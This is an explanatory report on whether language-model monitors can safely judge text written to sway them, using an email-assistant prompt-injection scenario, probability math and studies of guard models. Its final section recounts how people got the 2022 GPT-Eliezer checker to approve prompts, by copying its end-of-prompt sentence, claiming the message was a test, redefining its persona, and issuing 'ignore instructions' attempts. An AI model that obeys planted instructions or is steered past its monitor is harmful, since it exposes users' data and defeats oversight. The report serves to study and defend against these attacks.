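# Can a language model safely check text that may be written to influence it? Prompt injection and LLM monitors

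## What it means to have one language model check another

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies build chat assistants, email tools and coding agents on such models, and many of them run a second language model to check the first one's work. In this report, the main model is the one that serves the user, and the monitor is the one that checks it. Developers train the main model to refuse harmful requests, but Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that this training is brittle. The monitor can block what the training fails to stop. People could do the same job in principle, but a busy service handles far more text than anyone could pay them to read.

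The monitor has to read text too, though, and some of that text may come from the very person it exists to catch.

### One sequence of text

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The developer's instructions, the user's message and any document the model is to work on all have to go into this sequence. Most providers now offer a separate field for instructions, called the system prompt, but its contents end up in the same sequence. Simon Willison, who gave prompt injection its name, wrote in a 2024 note added to *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (Willison, 2022) that system prompts had not proved a fully reliable protection against instructions that arrive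 elsewhere in the prompt.

Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data. A database can accept a query in one channel and a customer's name in another, and it will never run the name as a command. Language models have no such boundary. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that they ever will, because a model only ever predicts the next token.

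A monitor is usually a fixed prompt with a gap in it. For each check, a program pastes the text into the gap and runs the model. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, gives an early template. The prompt starts with the task, which is to check one party's messages for unsafe content. It then lists the unsafe categories, with what the model should and should not do in each. The conversation follows, with markers at its beginning and end. The last part specifies the output format, which is "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the violated categories on the second. Llama Guard is a guard model, meaning that its developers trained it for this one job, using part of a set of 13,997 labelled examples. Other developers prompt a general-purpose model instead. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a design in between, where the developer supplies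 a written policy along with the content and the model reasons about both before it decides.

In their review of models that evaluate other models' work, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the general case as a function:

R = P_θ(X, C)

Here P_θ is the language model with parameters θ, X is the material to evaluate, C is the context (instructions, criteria and sometimes worked examples) and R is the result. The model computes R from X and C joined into one prompt, even though the notation lists them as separate arguments. An attacker who wrote part of X has therefore written part of the monitor's prompt, and any change to a prompt can shift the probability of "safe" and "unsafe".

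### Where a monitor can stand

Suppose Maria runs a small company and uses an email assistant that can search her inbox, open messages, draft replies and send them. She asks it to go through the new mail and answer a supplier's question about an invoice. One of the new messages is from a stranger, who has included a paragraph telling the assistant to forward the month's invoices to an outside address.

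People have carried out attacks of this sort. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) was a public contest built on a simulated email assistant. Participants had to write an email that the assistant would retrieve and that would get past its defences and make it call a tool. Participants succeeded, and Microsoft has issued a formal vulnerability notice for an email-based attack on a real product.

Maria's provider could put a monitor in one or more of four places. *guardscope* (2026) surveys toolkits such as NeMo Guardrails, which let a developer define checks on input, output and execution.

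**Before the main model (input).** The monitor checks what goes into the main model. In Maria's case, that includes her request and an email that anyone who knows her address could have written. A monitor that checks only her request will miss the stranger's paragraph, because it has to read that paragraph in full to catch it. *MAS-Guard* (2026) uses separate checks for instructions in the user's own messages and instructions in whatever a tool returns, such as an opened email.

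**After the main model (output).** Here the monitor checks the summary or draft reply before Maria sees it. Llama Guard has a version of its template for this because Inan and colleagues treat judging user messages, which mostly ask for information, as a different task from judging assistant messages, which mostly provide it. Although the main model wrote this text, some of it may still come from the stranger. A summary can repeat sentences from the stranger's email, and if the main model has already followed the planted instruction, its output is partly what the stranger wanted.

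An assistant that can send mail is an agent. Its software runs the model in a loop, and at each step the model can propose a tool call, such as sending a message. A monitor can check each proposed call before the software executes it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the call with the user's request and, if the two do not fit, can block the call or ask the user to confirm. Suppose Maria asked for a reply to a supplier, but the proposed call would send a batch of invoices to someone else. The main model wrote that call using an address from the stranger's text. How much more of that text the monitor receives depends on what the developer pastes into the template. The developer may include the entire conversation, with any opened emails, or much less. In the coding tool described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude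 Code auto mode*, the action monitor receives no tool results.

**As a grader of finished work.** A grader returns a score or a ranking, while the other monitors decide whether to allow something. Maria's provider might have a model score a sample of each week's replies for accuracy, or pick the best of three drafts. To judge whether a reply answers an email, the grader needs to read the email, so it can also be exposed to the stranger's words. In other settings, the author of the work stands to gain from influencing the grader. David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. Developers also use graders to compare models on benchmarks and to supply the scores in some kinds of training, where a manipulated grader causes harm even if nobody attacks a product.

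Security people call text untrusted if an attacker could have written it, whether or not one did. All of Maria's incoming mail is therefore untrusted, including the supplier's honest question. The provider of a private assistant can reasonably trust Maria's own request, but the user of a public chatbot may be the attacker.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in untrusted text so that a model follows them instead of its operator's. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies these attacks by who the attacker is. In a direct prompt injection, the system's own user types instructions meant to override the developer's. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party with no access to the conversation plants instructions in a web page, file or email that the model will later read. The stranger's email is an indirect injection, and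 NIST notes that the user is often the victim of such attacks.

A request can also be harmful without containing an injection. If someone asks a chatbot outright for a fraudulent letter from a bank, nothing in the message competes with the developer's instructions, and the model or its monitor only has to recognise that the request is harmful. NIST uses "jailbreak" for a direct attack that aims to get round the restrictions on what a model will produce. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, which Willison has objected to in his series *Prompt injection*. The difference matters in practice for monitors because an injected instruction, such as "Forward the invoices to this address", can be one that would be ordinary if Maria had written it.

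To measure how much this matters, Pramod and colleagues built some 6,200 transcripts of agents at work and ran 17 monitor configurations over them. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps, and in others an injection arrives through a tool. They scored the monitors by AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful transcript as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. On the injections, monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52, while those that judged the agent's action scored 0.99. The guard models in the test had no category for an agent that follows a stranger's orders, which probably explains some of the gap. All the injections used one known style of attack, so the 0.99 may not carry over to other styles.

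An injection can target the monitor as well as the main model. Willison's 2022 essay includes an example by Marco Bueno, with one instruction for the main model and a second for any detector that might be checking the message. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), practitioners ranked prompt injection first on the risk list of OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, for the third year running. The headline suggests that this ranking reflects their judgement of the danger more than a count of recorded attacks.

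### Counting a monitor's mistakes

The monitor's answer is its verdict, which can be safe or unsafe, allow or block, or a score. A one-word verdict normally has a number behind it. Llama Guard's first token, for example, is either "safe" or "unsafe", and a developer can read the probability the model gave to "unsafe" and choose the threshold above which the system blocks. Other monitors write out a suspicion score, from 1 to 10 in the tests by Pramod and colleagues, and the developer sets the threshold on that scale.

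Two rates describe how well a monitor does at a given threshold. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful cases it lets through. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases it blocks. Suppose Maria's provider tests an input monitor on 10,100 emails, of which 100 contain an attack (the numbers are invented):

| Emails | Total | Blocked at threshold 0.5 | Blocked at threshold 0.9 |
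|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 200 | 20 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor misses 10 of the 100 harmful emails, a miss rate of 10%, and blocks 200 of the 10,000 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 2%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.2% but triples the misses. Harmless mail is so much more common than harmful mail that even with a 2% false-alarm rate, 200 of the 290 blocked emails are harmless. This is why Pramod and colleagues first fix the false-alarm rate at a level the operator has the capacity to review, then measure how many attacks a monitor catches.

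Real systems show the same tradeoff between false alarms and misses. The quick first stage of Anthropic's action monitor blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check of whatever the first stage flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The false-alarm figures come from 10,000 real actions and the miss figures from only 52, so the 17% is a rough estimate.

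The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If a stranger sends Maria's assistant 50 crafted emails, the monitor misses 10, and the main model follows the instructions in 4 of those, then the miss rate is 20% and the attack success rate is 8%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports attack success rates from a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. The testers made 720 attempts, ten at each of 72 injection scenarios. They recorded a rate of 5.83%, or 42 successful attacks, for a competitor's agent under its own automatic review.

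An attack success rate describes a single attempt, and attackers can usually make more than one. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The measured rate also depends on how hard the testers tried. In an adaptive test, the attackers know the defence and adjust to it, as the participants in *LLMail-Inject* did. A low success rate in such a test is stronger evidence that the defence works than the same rate against a fixed list of old attacks.

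The question is whether a language model can reliably judge text that someone may have written to change its verdict. Willison and others think it can't, because the monitor has the same weakness as the model it checks, and an attacker who can sway one can learn to sway both. Many of the developers who run monitors reply that a check can be useful without being perfect, provided that it makes attacks harder and is one safeguard among several. Others would have the monitor compare the agent's actions with the user's request, without ever reading the stranger's text.

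## How the text a monitor reads changes its verdict

The text under review is part of the monitor's prompt, so changing the text generally changes the probabilities behind the verdict. Concern about monitors starts from this fact, but it is true of good monitors as well as bad ones, and it does not establish how large the change is or whether an attacker can choose its direction.

### From the prompt to the probabilities

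With C for the monitor's instructions and X for the text under review, as before, a verdict v has the probability

P(v | C, X)

where the bar means "given".

The model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "forward" has the same embedding whether Maria's provider wrote it in the instructions or the stranger wrote it in the email. A stack of layers then updates these numbers, and in each layer a step called attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones. The result is a weighted sum, which Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split according to who wrote the tokens:

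h = Σ_{j in T} a_j W h_j + Σ_{j in U} a_j W h_j

T is the set of positions with trusted tokens, and U is the set with untrusted ones. At the position where the model is about to give its verdict, attention adds up a_j W h_j over every position j in T and U. Here h_j is the list of numbers at position j, W is a matrix fixed by training, and a_j is the weight on position j. In standard attention the weights are all positive and add up to 1, so the untrusted tokens enter the sum, and any weight they get leaves less for the instructions.

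The contributions could still cancel out, so that two different emails left the model in the same state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that this almost never happens. The theorem covers the usual kind of language model, provided that its components are smooth functions, its parameters start from random values and its training consists of finitely many ordinary gradient steps. Under those conditions, any two different prompts produce different states at the last position with probability one. Someone could build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings, and the proof doesn't cover models whose parameters have been rounded to save memory. The team also ran billions of comparisons on six real models and found no two prompts that produced the same state.

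The last position matters because the model computes its next-token probabilities from it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), a paper on another subject, sketches in an appendix how to extend the proof from the internal numbers to those probabilities. The extension covers the whole list of probabilities, not specifically the two for "safe" and "unsafe", but it would be an odd coincidence if those two kept exactly the same ratio while the rest changed.

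### From probabilities to a decision

The model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score. Call the scores of the two verdict words z_u (for "unsafe") and z_s (for "safe"). If the developer ignores every other token, a function called the softmax turns the two scores into a probability:

P(unsafe) = e^{z_u} / (e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}) = 1 / (1 + e^{−L}), where L = z_u − z_s

L is the log-odds of "unsafe", the natural logarithm of P(unsafe)/P(safe). At L = 0 the two verdicts are equally likely, and each increase of 1 in L multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by e, or about 2.7.

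Guard models work this way in practice, with small refinements. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a guard model that answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text is risky. A model may spread its probability over "Yes", "yes" and other spellings, so for each word the scoring program adds up the probabilities of the top tokens that contain it.

Suppose the stranger's email gets log-odds of +2, and he then edits it until the log-odds fall. The numbers are invented. The last row is the supplier's honest question about an invoice.

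| Email | Log-odds of "unsafe" | P(unsafe) | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's first version | +2 | 0.88 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Edited, log-odds down by 1 | +1 | 0.73 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Edited, log-odds down by 3 | −1 | 0.27 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Supplier's question | −1.2 | 0.23 | Allowed | Blocked |

A drop of 1 in log-odds changes the probability but not the decision. A drop of 3 gets the email past a threshold of 0.5. Maria's provider could catch it by lowering the threshold to 0.2, but then the monitor would also block email from the supplier. In log-odds, the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.2 are 0 and about −1.4, so the stranger needs a drop of more than 2 to pass the first and can still pass the second with a drop of more than 3.4.

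The starting score matters as much as the size of the drop. If the first version had been blatant enough to score +6, a drop of 3 would have taken its probability from 0.998 to 0.95, and the monitor would still have blocked it at both thresholds. Harmful texts that already look fairly innocent need the smallest drop to get past the monitor.

The developer can't do any of this tuning by looking only at the word the monitor writes. People noticed this as early as December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out. Aligned AI's *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking*, posted on the forum LessWrong, proposed having a second language model check every prompt before ChatGPT received it. The checker was told to play Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher known for his pessimism, and to answer yes or no and then explain its thinking step by step. Commenters pointed out that the explanation could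 not affect the decision, because the model had already written its yes or no. One suggested comparing the probability the model gave to "Yes" as its first word with a safety threshold, which a developer could set as cautiously as needed.

Another commenter asked the checker to state its confidence as a percentage. On repeated runs the answer went from 90% "no" to 100% "yes", and then to 100% "no" with an explanation that clearly meant yes. The model samples a written percentage token by token, like any other text, so it can change between runs. The probability of the first token is computed directly, without sampling, so the same prompt will give nearly the same number each time. That number may still be badly calibrated, meaning that texts scored at 0.8 need not be harmful 80% of the time.

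If the software draws the verdict at random from the probabilities, the stranger's unedited email, at 0.88, gets through about 12% of the time. If he sends it ten times and the draws are independent, there is about a 72% chance that at least one copy gets through, even though he hasn't influenced the monitor. A fixed threshold would have blocked all ten. Even so, guardrails typically return only a label, according to *ProbGuard* (2026), which proposes estimating a probability of harm instead.

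### Evidence, accident and command

Every monitor that works is designed to let the text affect its verdict, so that effect is not an objection by itself. A monitor that the text could not affect would give every email the same probability, so at any threshold it would block all of them or none. If it drew its verdicts at random instead, it would block harmful and harmless email at the same rate. The reasons for the effect matter, and there are at least three.

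The first is evidence. An email that asks for a month of invoices to go to an unknown address is more likely to be an attack than one that asks when an invoice is due, and the verdict should reflect that. Probability theory even gives the right amount. For an ideal monitor,

log-odds after reading = ln(P(harmful)/P(harmless)) + ln(P(X | harmful)/P(X | harmless))

The first term measures how common attacks are. It is ln(100/10,000), or about −4.6, in the earlier invented batch of 10,100 emails, of which 100 contained an attack. The second term is how much the text should shift the verdict. For the total to reach +2, an email's wording would have to be about 740 times as likely in an attack as in harmless mail. Real monitors do not compute this sum, and nobody knows the true probabilities, but the sum shows how large a justified shift would be.

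An accidental shift in the log-odds has nothing to do with harm, and nobody has to intend it. An email's length or format may cause one, and so may the other text in the prompt, though how much these things move real monitors has to be measured. In the LessWrong thread, one person tried four harmless prompts, including a request for ideas for a ten-year-old's birthday, and the checker rejected them all. Another got the birthday request through by asking for safe ideas and adding that they must not be harmful. The extra words perhaps carried a little evidence, but the request was already harmless without them.

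The third kind is command, where the writer tells the monitor what to answer. The stranger might add a line asking any program that checks the message to pass it. If anything, such a line is evidence that the email is harmful, since honest people rarely address a spam filter. But the model may also follow the instruction, so the same words can push the log-odds in both directions. Suppose the line is worth +4 as a warning sign and −5 as an instruction that the model tends to follow (again, invented numbers). The net effect is −1, which helps the stranger. If the instruction were worth −3 instead, the net effect would be +1 and the line would count against him. Developers who train a monitor on examples of such lines are trying to strengthen the first effect and weaken the second.

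A lie is harder to classify. If the stranger claims to be Maria's accountant, a monitor that accepts this may draw a reasonable conclusion from a false premise. I would count that as forged evidence, which could fool a human checker too. The danger specific to using a language model as the checker comes mostly from accidents and commands.

Pant and colleagues define a property called semantic-faithful control, which formally separates some of these cases. If two untrusted texts X and X′ mean the same for the task at hand, the model must be equally likely to refuse, call a tool or make other such decisions whichever one it reads. A monitor with this property can still change its verdict because of evidence in the text, but not because of accidental features that leave the meaning unchanged. Whether commands can change the verdict depends on which texts count as meaning the same. Pant and colleagues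 mostly use a narrow definition, under which two texts are equivalent if they differ only in encoding, for example through lookalike characters or a string of meaningless tokens at the end. An instruction in plain English is then new content, and the verdict may depend on it. A monitor's developer would want a broader definition that treats two emails as equivalent if they are equally harmful, but this requires someone to decide which emails are equally harmful.

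Commands are also easier for an attacker to write, but the monitor can learn to recognise them. To exploit an accident, the attacker usually has to try variants until one happens to lower the score, and the resulting text may have no recognisable pattern.

### How far the argument reaches

A shift in probability from 0.8800 to 0.8799 satisfies the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues but doesn't change the verdict. To know whether an attacker can decide the verdict, we also need to know how far text can move the probabilities and whether anyone can find text that moves them that far.

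In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) studied the first question using control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. They took 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia, each with the token that actually came next, and searched for up to 10 tokens to put before each passage so that the model would rank that next token as most probable. They succeeded more than 97% of the time on three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. When the target was instead one of the 75 tokens the model already considered most probable, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking of tokens by probability, the success rate on Falcon-7b was only 46%, although four or fewer added tokens were enough to make a few of the least probable tokens the most probable.

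A monitor's instructions make "safe" and "unsafe" the two likeliest answers, so the 85% figure is probably the closest to a monitor's situation. It doesn't estimate how often a monitor would fail, because the tests used small models from 2023 that weren't trained as chat assistants or monitors, and passages of at most 32 tokens. The search for longer prompts also used the models' internal gradients, which an attacker on a closed service cannot see. The true rates could be higher, though, because a search can fail even when a suitable prompt exists.

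In the same paper, Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on the attacker's influence over a single attention layer. The attacker can't produce some outputs if the fixed part of the input pulls too strongly away from them. The attacker's k tokens can offset a pull of at most kγ, where γ depends on the fixed text, the layer's parameters and the size of the embeddings. This limit rises with every token the attacker may add, and the proof doesn't extend to a complete model.

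*Taming AI Bots* (2023) distinguishes two senses of "reachable": the model produces an output with some probability above zero, or it produces the output almost surely. A language model gives nearly every token some probability, so the weaker sense is of little interest for a monitor. The stranger wants "safe" to be probable enough to pass the monitor's threshold.

The best-known result on that stronger sense concerns main models. In Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, the model's distribution over text is a mixture:

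P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1, and sentences from P₋ average at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. The two components must also stay distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence drawn from P₋ must, on average, raise the log-likelihood ratio of P₋ to P₊ by more than β, however long the prompt already is.

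Under these assumptions, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero, and its length in sentences is

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

As in the log-odds sum above, the bad component starts with log-odds of about ln α, and each sentence adds roughly β. If ln(1/α) = 20, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bad component starts with a weight of about two in a billion, and the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. The first two values lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues consider possible for Meta's Llama models. Making α a thousand times smaller would add less than one to the formula's result. In this model, training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it therefore gives very little protection.

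A second theorem covers a fixed protective prompt that comes first, similar to a monitor's instructions. With some further assumptions, the attacker's text only has to grow in proportion to the length of that prompt, so longer instructions require a longer attack but do not rule it out.

Wolf and colleagues tried the recipe on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the bad component, P₋, from a real model, so they trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable and used its sentences as the prompt. The original model's answers became disagreeable after about three sentences, and a standard protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence. This fits the theory but doesn't confirm that the model is a mixture of this sort. Wolf and colleagues note that the guarantee covers only the next sentence the model writes, that behaviour is harder to score than they assume, and that a real attacker has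 no access to P₋ and needs a substitute.

This theorem also doesn't fully match an attack on a monitor, because the stranger needs a text that makes the monitor answer "safe" and still makes Maria's assistant forward the invoices. Getting a "safe" answer alone is trivial, since a birthday greeting does it. In the first theorem, the attacker writes the whole prompt and has only one aim. In the second, the fixed part has to come from the well-behaved component, whereas the stranger's email has to keep its harmful paragraph. The result makes it plausible that enough added text could outweigh that paragraph, but does not prove it.

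Pant and colleagues argue for a broader impossibility. They ask how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted content by looking at the model's internal numbers alone. If both are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of content produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 if the distributions never overlap. At the level of embeddings they must overlap, since instructions and emails share words such as "the" and "you". In later layers, where context has changed the numbers, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove one. They add that no finite set of training examples can certify that a model treats all encodings of a text alike, and conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

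The authors say that defences that fall short of a guarantee may still differ greatly in how well they work. A TV of 0.98 would allow an error rate of 1%, which many operators would accept if it also held against attackers who adapt. The theorem does not cover designs that keep instructions and data in separate channels or leave the final decision to ordinary software.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a program which rewrites prompts before they reach a model cannot have three properties at once: giving similar prompts similar rewrites, leaving safe prompts alone and making every output safe. The paper lists discrete classifiers, output filters and combinations of several defences as exceptions, although its introduction mentions input classifiers as an example of the defences it covers. A monitor that blocks a text without rewriting it is a discrete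 classifier, so the proof does not show that it must fail.

### What a one-word answer changes

Many monitors are allowed to answer with only one word, which limits the damage an injection can do. Such a monitor cannot repeat its confidential instructions, draft an email or pass untrusted text on to another model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes attacks partly by what an injection can achieve once a model obeys it. That may be a tool call in an ordinary agent, but it is a corrupted answer in a design that uses two models and gives no tools to the one that reads untrusted text.

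An attacker targeting a monitor, though, only wants to corrupt its answer. Restricting the monitor's output to "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't change the relative odds of the two, so the email that scored −1 in the table still scores −1. Bhargava and colleagues also targeted a single output token in their experiments, because that case was the easiest to compute.

Restricting the answer to "safe" or "unsafe" can hide signs that the monitor is confused. Suppose the stranger's email leads the monitor to give "unsafe" a probability of 0.0003, "safe" 0.0007 and everything else the remaining 0.999. A program that compares only the two verdict words will report a 30% chance of "unsafe", which looks like an ordinary verdict leaning towards "safe". A developer can add the two words' original probabilities and send the email to a person if the total is unusually low.

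A monitor that must answer at once also has no room to work anything out. The LessWrong commenters recommended putting the reasoning before the verdict for this reason, and Aligned AI agreed to change the order. With r for the reasoning, the probability of a verdict becomes

P(v | C, X) = Σ_r P(r | C, X) · P(v | C, X, r)

where the sum runs over everything the monitor might write before it decides. X now appears twice, because the email affects both the reasoning and the verdict that follows it. The monitor may use the extra steps to recognise a command for what it is, or it may repeat the stranger's claims and then rely on them. Reading the verdict's probability also becomes less informative, since a single run gives only P(v | C, X, r) for the reasoning that the model happened to write. A developer who wants the full probability has to run the monitor several times and average the results,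 which costs more for every email.

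## The view that a second model shares the first one's weakness

By September 2022, one of the most common proposed remedies for prompt injection was adding a language model to look for it in the user's text or in the main model's output. Willison wrote that he did not know how to solve the problem but was "very confident that adding more AI is not the right way to go". He gave four reasons, and better models have weakened some of them more than others.

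### Willison's four reasons

The detector has to read the untrusted text as part of its prompt, so an attacker can address the detector as well as the main model. This was true in 2022 and is still true of the models of 2026. Willison's favourite example was Marco Bueno's two-part message. An attacker can add a sentence for the detector without knowing its instructions, or even whether there is a detector. How often the extra sentence works depends on the model, which may treat it as a warning sign.

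Filters also block harmless text. In the 2000s, attackers posted comments containing code that ran in other visitors' browsers. Many sites responded by deleting anything that looked like an HTML tag, the markup that tells a browser how to display a page. This removed the malicious tags but also kept people from discussing HTML on those sites. Willison expected injection filters to cause the same problem. A translation tool with such a filter could not translate his post, because the post discusses injections and quotes one.

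A tag remover only matches characters, whereas a good language model may recognise that an article describes an attack without attempting one. Of the four reasons, this one depends most on the quality of the model. But even a filter that understood the post perfectly would have some trouble, because the post contains Bueno's example word for word, and a translation model might follow it whatever Willison's purpose was in quoting it. If the filter blocks the post, an honest user doesn't get a translation, and if it doesn't, the main model receives a real injection. Web developers can avoid this choice by converting a tag into characters that the browser displays but never runs.

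Willison also thinks that a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough in security, because attackers will find the remaining 1%. One reason is that they can keep trying. Another is that a 1% miss rate is an average over texts that testers happened to collect, while the attacker chooses which text to send. Once the stranger has found an email that works, he can send it to every customer of Maria's provider and pass it on to others. Willison had just seen this happen with attacks on a Twitter bot, which people quickly adapted with no skill beyond typing English. A better model makes a successful text harder to find, but the attacker can still search for one and send it. The argument depends more on what is at stake than on how good the model is. Willison accepts that 95% may be good enough for some applications, and he doubts that it matters if a user types something malicious and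 privately gets a strange answer.

His remaining reason is that nobody can verify what the added model will do. He compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters part of a database command in a form's customer name field, and the program pastes it into its own command. A parameterised query reliably prevents this by sending the name to the database separately from the command. Developers sometimes forget to use one, but the fix is obvious and works for every possible name. A developer who tries to fix a vulnerability by adding another model may get better test results, but cannot know whether the vulnerability is gone. This is still true, as it was in 2022, because tests cover only the texts that somebody tried.

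Willison (2025) returned to the point because people kept telling him that no security fix is 100% certain. He replied that parameterised queries are 100% effective when developers apply them correctly, and that no use of the databases they protect would be safe if the protection were only 99% effective.

The comparison fits only part of a monitor's job. A parameterised query stops data from being run as a command, but it doesn't check whether the data is genuine, so a database will store a fraudulent invoice just as it stores a real one. It is reasonable to want a guarantee that a stranger's email cannot take over Maria's assistant. But when a monitor has to decide whether a user's request is harmful, there is no error-free method to compare it with, because people make mistakes about that too.

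In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) objects to injection protections that rely on AI for a slightly different reason, because they are non-deterministic. This objection seems weaker. A developer can remove most of the randomness by applying a fixed threshold to the verdict's probability, but the monitor could still be consistently wrong about a text that nobody has tested. Willison prefers a sandbox, which is ordinary software that limits which files and network connections an agent can use, and these limits stay the same whatever the agent has read.

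### Filters as products

Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a contest that collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he criticises companies that sell guardrails, his term for models that classify a main model's inputs and outputs. He describes a typical sale, though he admits his account is somewhat speculative. The vendor runs an automated attack tool on the customer's model, shows the customer the many prompts that worked, and offers a guardrail that supposedly catches almost all attacks. Such tools succeed against every current model, so the customer learns very little from the demonstration. Schulhoff expects the same tool to break the vendor's guardrail too.

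Schulhoff's most useful criticism is that vendors usually test a guardrail on a fixed list of prompts written to attack other models, so a low miss rate is no evidence about prompts aimed at the guardrail itself. He and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic ran adaptive tests on guardrails and other defences. He reports that all of them broke, and that attacks succeeded far more often than the defences' developers had claimed.

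He also points out that the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 is a one followed by a million zeros, so a guardrail that stops 99% of them would still miss a one followed by 999,998 zeros. The size of these numbers adds little to the argument, because a random sample of a few thousand prompts would give a good estimate of the miss rate however many prompts exist, just as a pollster doesn't need to ask every voter. The estimate is misleading because attackers don't choose prompts at random, which is also the problem with fixed lists.

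Participants in Schulhoff's live contests took a bit longer to get past guardrails but did not give up, which is some evidence against the claim that guardrails at least discourage attackers. But people who enter such a contest want to break something, and they may be more patient than a criminal who can pick another target.

Schulhoff has a commercial interest, as he sells courses and attack testing to companies that might buy a guardrail. According to Lenny's Newsletter's *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, large companies use his dataset to benchmark their systems' security. If they only replay the attacks in it, they are running the kind of fixed test he objects to. He thinks a chatbot without access to tools or data can't do much harm that its users couldn't do elsewhere. The serious case, in his view, is an assistant like Maria's, which reads mail from strangers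 and can also send mail.

### The checker of December 2022

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman of Aligned AI posted their proposal for a prompt checker on 6 December 2022. Users had broken ChatGPT's safeguards on its first day, mainly by asking indirectly, for instance by having a story character explain something ChatGPT would otherwise have refused to explain. OpenAI seemed to be responding mostly by moderating the output.

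Armstrong and Gorman used a second ChatGPT session as their checker. They told it to act as Yudkowsky, warned it that malicious hackers were writing some of the prompts, and asked whether it would let a given prompt through to ChatGPT. If it said no, the user would get an error message. The checker refused requests for a poem about burglary, an explanation of tax fraud in a comic dialect, and a drug recipe inside a story about an oracle. It also refused two versions of a role-play about an AI with a secret plan, but approved a third version with the hints of bad intent removed.

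Armstrong and Gorman gave 95% odds that someone would break this exact version within a week. They gave 70% odds that variants would be somewhat useful for the safety of AI short of superintelligence, and 40% odds that they would be useful for superintelligent AI, partly because they expected better models to make better checkers.

Readers soon posted prompts that the checker approved. The checker's template ended with a fixed sentence saying that the user's prompt was over, so some readers copied that sentence into their prompts and followed it with an invented verdict or new instructions. Others claimed that the message was only a test of the system and that the correct answer was yes. Others redefined the persona so that the character the checker was playing would approve the request.

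A successful attack had to get a prompt approved and also produce a harmful answer. When Beth Barnes posted the first of her prompts, Gorman replied that the verdict seemed correct, because ChatGPT produced nothing dangerous when given the prompt. Barnes then posted one that passed the checker and led to a harmful answer, though from what she called "raw gpt" rather than ChatGPT. Another reader objected that the attacker still couldn't choose the topic of the harmful answer, and Barnes replied with a version designed to allow that. ViktoriaMalyasova, another commenter, got a prompt approved, but ChatGPT then failed to produce the instructions she wanted.

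Cruder attempts failed even in 2022. One reader told the checker to ignore its instructions and approve the prompt, and it flagged this as manipulation. Julian Bradshaw pleaded with it not to block his message, but it blocked the message every time he ran the test. One of its explanations was that someone who asks not to be blocked probably knows that the prompt is dangerous. Addressing the checker was therefore not enough, and an attacker also had to find wording that it would accept.

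A footnote to the published template recommended keeping the user's text from being confused with the rest of the prompt, but the template did not do this. Marking each line of the user's text stopped some of the attacks, but ViktoriaMalyasova revised hers and got it through with the marks in place.

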